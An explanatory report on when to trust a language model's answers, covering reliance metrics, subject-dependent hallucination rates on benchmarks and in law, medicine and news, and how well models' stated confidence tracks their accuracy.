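# When to Trust an LLM's Answer: Subject Matter, Prompting Skill and Joint Human–AI Reliability

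## What does it mean to trust an answer the right amount?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. People consult LLMs about medicines, contracts, tax, homework and code, and usually decide for themselves what to do with the answer. The aim is to follow the advice when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong, which researchers who study advice from machines call *appropriate reliance*.

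Suppose two people ask the same model whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure medicine. One, a nurse, names her two tablets, an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, and adds that her last kidney test was poor. The other types one line about "blood pressure pills". The details matter because ibuprofen taken with those two drugs can injure the kidneys, while the danger is smaller with some other blood pressure medicines. Only the nurse would notice if the reply overlooked the diuretic.

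The nurse can end up acting on far fewer wrong answers than the other person, even though they use the same model. In an invented example, each asks it 100 questions of this kind, and it answers 90 correctly for the nurse and 70 for the other person. The nurse spots eight of her ten wrong answers and acts on the other two. The other person spots three of 30 and acts on the other 27. Neither rejects a correct answer.

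The answer a person ends up with depends on the subject, the elicitation and the check. The subject sets how often the model is right about that kind of question. Elicitation means getting the relevant facts from the person into the conversation and the relevant knowledge out of the model. The check is whatever the person does to catch a wrong reply before using it. The nurse and the other person asked about the same subject but differed in their elicitation and checking.

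### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief or attitude about how reliable the model is. *Reliance* is whether the person adopts its answer. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, in which a client doesn't trust the bank's adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

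Questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people.

A person can rely on an LLM too much or too little. *Overreliance* is adopting its wrong answers, and *underreliance* is rejecting its right ones.

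### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. A person can easily have calibration without discrimination.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each get 100 answers from a model, 70 of them right. Ana has read that the model is right 70% of the time on such questions, so she is 70% confident in every answer. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help her tell the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones. Ben is 85% confident in 80 of his answers, and 68 of those are right. He is 10% confident in the other 20, and two of those are right. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but if each has time to look up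 20 answers, Ben will find 18 of his 30 errors by checking the ones he doubts, while Ana, picking at random, can expect to find six.

In an experiment, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found people much like Ana. They showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants had too little training to solve reliably. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong. Those who saw the answers without explanations judged 57.3% of them correct, not far from the true 50%. Yet only 53.8% of their individual judgements were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. They accepted 60.9% of the right answers, which implies that they also accepted about 53% of the wrong ones. The experiment deliberately gave participants no way to verify the answers,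 so the result describes how well they judged from appearances, not how well they could have judged with a textbook.

Lee and See drew a similar distinction between "calibration", the match between trust and a machine's capabilities, and "resolution", how finely trust follows differences in capability. They added a third term, "specificity", for whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the system as a whole. Someone who trusts a model equally on drug doses and song lyrics has low functional specificity.

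### From autopilots to language models

The worry is older than LLMs. Lee and See open with the crew of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane, and with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before running aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

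In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied *automation bias* in airline pilots, meaning the errors people make when they use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows a machine's instruction despite available evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both attitude and behaviour. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft task with 100 events to respond to, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the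 experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. These students were too distrustful in their attitude, estimating the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%, even though they complied too readily on those six events. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials in which AI support helped clinicians find more cancers in mammograms, along with smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's incorrect advice. The evidence of benefit is stronger, since most of the evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies.

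Psychologists and economists argued about whether people follow machines too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimates from a picture and forecasts of how popular songs would become. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

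Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), treats aversion to AI and appreciation of it as patterns that depend on the setting, not as opposing traits. On that view, the question of whether people trust AI too much in general has no good answer. A study has to record when the advice was right and what people did in each case.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Schemmer and colleagues do this by asking people for an answer before they see the model's advice and a final answer afterwards. They look only at cases where the person and the model disagreed and one of them was right. Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no questions.

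| First answers | Cases | What the person then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, model right | 45 | keeps the shared answer | 45 |
| Person wrong, model right | 30 | switches in 18, stays in 12 | 18 |
| Person right, model wrong | 15 | stays in 9, switches in 6 | 9 |
| Person wrong, model wrong | 10 | keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 72 |

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people switched to the model's answer when they were at first wrong and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often people kept their own answer when they were at first right and the model was wrong.

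RAIR = 18 / 30 = 60%

RSR = 9 / 15 = 60%

A perfect judge would score 100% on both. The 12 cases of staying wrong are underreliance, and the 6 cases of switching to a wrong answer are overreliance. Both scores exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the model or on themselves.

The two fractions need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a small text classifier that was right on half of the reviews used in the study. In the group that got advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look much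 more like the result of people's general reluctance to change their answers.

### Why acceptance alone proves little

In the table above, the person's final answer matches the model's in 79 of 100 cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction. It includes 55 cases in which the person already had the same answer, so the paper also uses the switch fraction, which counts only initial disagreements: here 24 switches out of 45, or 53%. Neither number reveals whether the person switched in the right places. Three users could face the same 100 questions, with the same first answers, and switch 24 times each:

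| Switches to right answers (of 30) | Switches to wrong answers (of 15) | Final answers that match the model's | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 79% | 84 |
| 18 | 6 | 79% | 72 |
| 9 | 15 | 79% | 54 |

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They compare the person with two ideal decision-makers who see the same information, one free to switch whenever it helps and one held to the person's reliance level. Suppose the information in the invented example is enough to settle every disagreement. The first ideal decision-maker switches 30 times and gets 90 right. The second can switch only 24 times and gets 84 right. The user, who scored 72, therefore loses six answers by switching too seldom (reliance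 loss) and 12 by switching in the wrong places (discrimination loss). Advice to "trust the model more" would address the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

The same example shows why Guo and colleagues object to the usual labels. The user overrelied in six individual cases but underrelied overall, switching 24 times when 30 would have been ideal. Judging by outcome can also mislead, because someone who cannot check an answer and follows a model that is right 95% of the time has decided sensibly even when the answer is wrong.

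Researchers also use different terms for the same behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure reliance, lists one scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "correct AI reliance" and another in which it counts as "beneficial over-reliance". A rise in the share of good decisions doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised that share by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. People followed advice more often, but the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

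### When the pair counts as better

A *human–AI team* is a person and a model that produce one final answer together, with the person deciding. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, means that it does better than the person alone and better than the model alone:

team accuracy > max(person's accuracy, model's accuracy)

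In the table of 100 decisions, the person alone gets 60 right, the model alone 75 and the team 72. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the team does better than the person but worse than the model. Accepting all of the model's advice would have gained the person 15 right answers instead of 12. If they had switched to the model's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where only the model was right, and still made the six switches from a right answer to a wrong one, the team would have got 78 right and beaten both.

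Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as complementarity, where the person and the model together outperform either alone. This is possible only if the person can recognise some of the model's errors. Otherwise, judging case by case does not help, and the best policy is always to follow whichever of the two is right more often. In the paper's hotel experiment, people who got advice without explanations scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% after the advice, so that group did not achieve even augmentation, which only requires people to do better with advice than without it.

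### Measuring overreliance on LLMs

All these measures assume a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and researchers should make measuring overreliance central to their work on LLMs, and that the older methods do not transfer well. A conversation with an LLM runs over many turns, and the model's wording may shape the person's thinking before they have a clear first answer. The replies are often long and partly right. People also use the same model for programming and for relationship advice, which has no answer key. A user choosing between two options may accept the model's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance.

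Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes instead. A user overrelies if they rely on the model and don't get what they wanted, and underrelies if they go without it and miss a result only the model would have given them. They would also record how often people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. The outcome test suits open-ended tasks better than an agreement fraction does, but it counts a sensible decision to rely on the model as overreliance if the result is unlucky.

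They consider the objection that the evidence of harm consists mostly of isolated cases. They answer that good measures do not yet exist and that slow harms, such as loss of skill, may become visible too late. Their answer is a reason to measure the harm, but not evidence that it is common.

Another objection is that the problem will shrink as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the errors of better models are harder to detect. Both can be true. If a model's errors fall from 20 to 5 in every 100 answers, while the share that a user catches falls from half to none, the user accepts 5 wrong answers instead of 10. The user is better off on average but no longer catches any errors, which matters most when a single wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, can do serious harm.

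## How much does reliability depend on the subject?

For someone who can't check an answer, the best first estimate of its reliability is the *base rate*, the share of a model's answers to that kind of question that are right. Base rates vary widely by subject. They also vary between models that have similar knowledge, because some guess when they lack the answer and others respond "I don't know", which is called *abstention*.

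### A test of knowledge and guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that measures knowledge and guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. The firm chose fields that depend on exact facts and together account for 44% of US wages.

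An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues also tried each question on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard. Each question has one short answer that only an expert is likely to know. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A second model grades the replies, and it would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

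The models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. They are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The score is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models in the first test scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth.

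The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than the name suggests:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but if the model answered half of the questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 2% of all the questions. Likewise, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong.

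Models improved quickly on the original questions. In November 2025 the highest accuracy was 39% and the highest score was 4.8. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 by the time the firm retired that version. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder.

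### From a benchmark score to a single answer

A user who has an answer in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right. Neither accuracy nor the hallucination rate gives that number, but the two together do. Call accuracy *a* and the hallucination rate *h*. The model answers a share *a* of all questions correctly. That leaves 1 − *a*, and it answers a share *h* of those wrongly. Among the answers it commits to, the share that is right is therefore:

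chance that a given answer is right = a / (a + (1 − a)h)

A user should trust two models' answers to very different degrees if their hallucination rates differ widely, even if each model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 30 of the other 50 questions, so each answer it gives has a 63% chance of being right. With a rate of 4%, it gives only two wrong answers, and the chance rises to 96%.

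The next table applies the formula to four current models on version 1.1. The words in brackets show how much reasoning each model was set to do before answering. Artificial Analysis published two of the numbers for each model, and the rest are calculated from those. The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

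| Model | Right, of 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Chance that a given answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four, yet its answers are right more often than those of Opus 5.5 because it has fewer questions left to guess on. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. When it did answer, it was right about 42% of the time. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% but a higher accuracy, and its answers were right about 44% of the time, so choosing Haiku for its lower hallucination rate would not have given a user more reliable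 answers.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions and about seven more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That would usually be true for a pub quiz, but someone looking up a drug dose would do better with Carbon or Argon, and a reference book for the questions those models don't answer.

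The percentages in the last column come from hard questions asked under unusual conditions. The models had no web search, which would help with many of these facts, and they were explicitly told they could abstain, which most users never tell them. The formula also leaves out partial answers, so a user who needs the exact figure should expect slightly worse results.

### Comparing subjects with one model

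Changing the subject can affect an LLM's reliability as much as changing the model. Suppose that, whatever the topic, a model guesses wrongly on half of the questions it can't answer and declines the rest. In a field where it knows 30% of the answers, a reply that attempts an answer has a 46% chance of being right. That chance rises to 79% where it knows 65% of the answers, and to 95% where it knows 90%.

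Artificial Analysis hasn't published the figures a user would need to work out these numbers for law or health. Its chart of the six domains colours models on a separate scale for each domain, from the worst model to the best. A lawyer can use the chart to choose a model, but not to tell whether models are more reliable in law than in medicine. Even raw scores would be hard to compare across domains, because the firm chose questions in every domain for their difficulty.

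Model rankings change from field to field. In the launch results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. These models are now out of date, but the results are a reason to look for tests in one's own field before trusting an overall ranking.

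### Mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, software can check many answers. A programmer can run tests on the code. A mathematician can ask for a formal proof and run it through a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. The model's success rate then matters less to the user, who can catch many of the failures before relying on them.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Artificial Analysis found in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Carbon solved 64% of them. A user would need those tests to tell which 36% of the model's attempts had failed.

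Current models are close to dependable on some hard calculations. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. Seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 from the version that counts towards its main ranking. This consistency matters more to a user than a high average, because most people ask only once.

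Checking has limits too. Tests can miss cases. FrontierCode 1.1 measures whether the maintainers of a real software project would accept a model's change, a stricter standard than whether the code runs, and Carbon scored 51%. A formal proof can be valid but prove a slightly different statement from the one the user intended.

### Medicine

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported on a study in the journal *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO directs a language model to work like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. An earlier version, described in a 2025 preprint, performed best with OpenAI's o3.

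On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Differences this large make it hard to argue that diagnosis itself is beyond current AI.

These results are less informative about a person at home with a chatbot. The simulation supplied an accurate finding for every question and test, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention. Lay users working with models have also done much worse than the models alone. The journal's cases all involve patients with a real and often rare disease, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose an illness in a healthy person.

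### Law

In the best-known test of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial products that search legal databases before answering, and to GPT-4 without search. The set included general research questions, questions that depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, and questions that contained a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

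Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, and GPT-4 was accurate on 49% and hallucinated on 43%. Most of the remaining responses were incomplete or refusals. If we exclude all the remaining responses, as the formula above does, about 79% of Lexis+ AI's answers were right, compared with 56% for Westlaw's tool and 53% for GPT-4. Westlaw's tool made fewer errors than GPT-4 but also gave fewer right answers, so a lawyer had little more reason to believe its answers than GPT-4's.

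Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The count shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often models make such errors. It could rise eightfold even as models improve, if many more lawyers use them and more judges and opposing lawyers check for fakes.

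A single invented case can ruin an otherwise sound brief, so one newer benchmark of legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. The benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice.

### News

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers were in 14 languages and came from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

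That number is often cited as the share of answers that misrepresented the news, for example on the data graphics site Voronoi. The most common problems were with sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included claims with no source and claims attributed to an outlet that hadn't made them. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know what happened. Results also differed by product, and 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing.

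These percentages don't support a ranking of the four fields, because the studies chose their questions differently and counted different kinds of failure, such as a missed diagnosis, a citation that doesn't support its claim or a missing attribution. Some of the studies also tested older models, from 2024 in the legal test and mid-2025 in the news test. The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose from 39% to 67% within a year of the benchmark's launch, so current assistants probably do better on law and news than these studies suggest, though it is unclear by how much.

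### Why some subjects are more reliable

Much of the difference in reliability between subjects depends on how often the relevant facts appear in a model's training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. A model is therefore likely to know more about ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys, which many pages discuss, than about the dosing of a drug for a disease with a few hundred patients.

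In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why reliability depends on the subject. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the initial training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. Developers can teach it to abstain in later training, but the paper argues that most benchmarks discourage this because a guess might earn a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. For this reason, AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer.

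Larger models hold more rare facts. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size among models whose size is public, but hallucination rates didn't reliably fall. A larger model may therefore hold more facts without being any better at detecting when it lacks one.

Recent facts are a separate difficulty because a model's training data end at a certain date, and even an event shortly before that date may appear in few documents. Fewer than 2% of the original questions in AA-Omniscience concerned facts that first became public in 2025, so a high score on it is little evidence that a model will be right about last week's court ruling or this year's tax thresholds.

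Web search can supply rare and recent facts, but the answer then depends on what the search finds and how well the model reads it. The model also needs some knowledge to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software). A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages on the wrong subject. The legal tools show that searching a good database doesn't remove the problem either.

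Training explains much of models' strength in mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This works best when a program can check which attempts succeeded. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained on problems whose answers could be checked by comparing the final result of a calculation or by running software tests. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt in a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A program can't check in the same way whether a summary of an election campaign is fair, so developers have to rely on human judgement or on other models, and either can reward an answer for sounding right.

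Finally, some questions have no single right answer. A question about a filing deadline has one once the user has named the court, but whether to settle depends on how much risk the client will bear and what a trial would cost them. A model may get every legal point right and still give advice that doesn't suit the client. Accuracy on a benchmark of short factual answers is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles questions without a single right answer.

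### When a question only looks easy

People usually judge reliability by difficulty. Someone who can solve a hard integral can add two numbers, so people naturally assume that a model that answers hard questions correctly will also get easy ones right.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science, each at many levels of difficulty. The models failed more often on questions that people rated as harder, but every model made some errors even at the lowest levels of difficulty. The newer models had improved mainly on hard questions. They had also largely stopped avoiding questions, and often gave wrong answers where older models had avoided answering.

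Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, leaves about half of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer when allowed to, so the trend away from abstention was not permanent. Newer models also make fewer errors on easy questions, but they still make some. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%.

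That is a demanding standard, because a model that gets a sum right 99.9% of the time has only a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. The result therefore doesn't mean that 7.6% of the model's easy answers are wrong. An error rate of 0.1% is negligible for a person who asks once, but a company that sends the same kind of question a million times would get 1,000 errors where nobody would think to look for them.

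Professionals misjudge difficulty as well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

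In another task that also looked like ordinary consulting, the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Details in the interviews pointed to a different answer from the one the spreadsheet suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. The researchers call the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do the "jagged frontier".

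The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The experiment therefore proves that such tasks exist and that experienced people can fail to spot them, but it doesn't show how common they are or where the boundary lies today. Models now work on much longer assignments of the same type. AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests them on projects that would run over several weeks, with thousands of files, including spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts.

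Reliability is still uneven. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AA-Omniscience when it came out in October 2026, but ranked behind Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase. MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the typical emergency cases than on the very hard ones, whereas the physicians did better on the typical ones. A doctor who trusted the system more on routine cases, as one would a human colleague, would have been mistaken, because it was no more accurate on them.

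## Does a model's stated confidence show when it is wrong?

A user who knows only how often a model is right about a subject has no reason to trust one of its answers on that subject more than another. The model's stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, much more in some models than in others. But people read too much into an assured tone, and a model makes some errors confidently every time.

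### Three kinds of confidence

An LLM writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and researchers use these probabilities to measure its *internal confidence*. On a multiple-choice question, they look at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D just before the model answers. If C has the highest probability, at 46%, that is the model's internal confidence in C. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the measure.

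*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own certainty, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or, if asked, as a number. *Consistency* is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question in several separate conversations. The answers can differ because models usually choose each token partly at random.

An ordinary user sees the stated confidence and can measure consistency with a little patience, but chat products don't normally display internal confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold it even from programmers who pay to use their best models.

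A model's internal probabilities may be the best signal of its confidence, but unfortunately they are hidden. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency and then by confidence expressed in words. Confidence stated as a number was the worst calibrated.

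Internal probabilities may not always do better than stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in which stated confidence did better for models trained to follow instructions. Terranova and colleagues found that this training makes internal confidence less well calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated, which might explain some of the disagreement.

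### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

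The stated probabilities were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than its own estimate.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence. The last column below shows what a model would have scored by giving its own average accuracy as its confidence every time, as Ana did in the first section. Comparing this with its actual score is one way to isolate the value of its stated confidence.

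| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6's stated probabilities were clearly useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no more useful than knowing its average accuracy, and a user of Flash-Lite would have done better to ignore its stated probabilities and assume 55% every time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

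Stated confidence also varied with the kind of question. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations and were suitably confident. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right among four options, although they were right more often than that.

Some of a good score therefore comes from distinguishing between kinds of questions. A model that states 95% confidence on arithmetic and 25% on the Madrid kiosk will do well overall even if it can't tell which of its arithmetic answers are wrong. Someone who asks only about tax law would get less help from the model's stated confidence than the table suggests.

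The leading developers have since released newer models. The best current models may well score higher, because larger models within a generation did better on the benchmark and GPT-5 did better when set to reason for longer. But a recent release date doesn't guarantee a better score, since Flash-Lite was one of the newest models tested.

The user's language matters too. Terranova and colleagues found better calibration in English than in the other languages they studied. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a test of seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of exam-style questions in African languages. In these languages, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 43 for internal probabilities. A model that claimed 90% confidence but was right 34% of the time would have a 56-point gap. In English the two methods did about equally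 well, and on a second set of questions they differed little even in the African languages.

### Why a model can sound surer than it is

When a model states its confidence, it is generating more text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do.

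Other evidence suggests that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they answered questions, with no mention of confidence, and trained a simple linear formula to predict from it how often a model would get each question right over repeated attempts. The predictions were well calibrated, but the models' stated confidence followed a different, almost unrelated pattern of internal activity. Adjusting that pattern brought stated confidence closer to accuracy, so developers may be able to narrow the gap.

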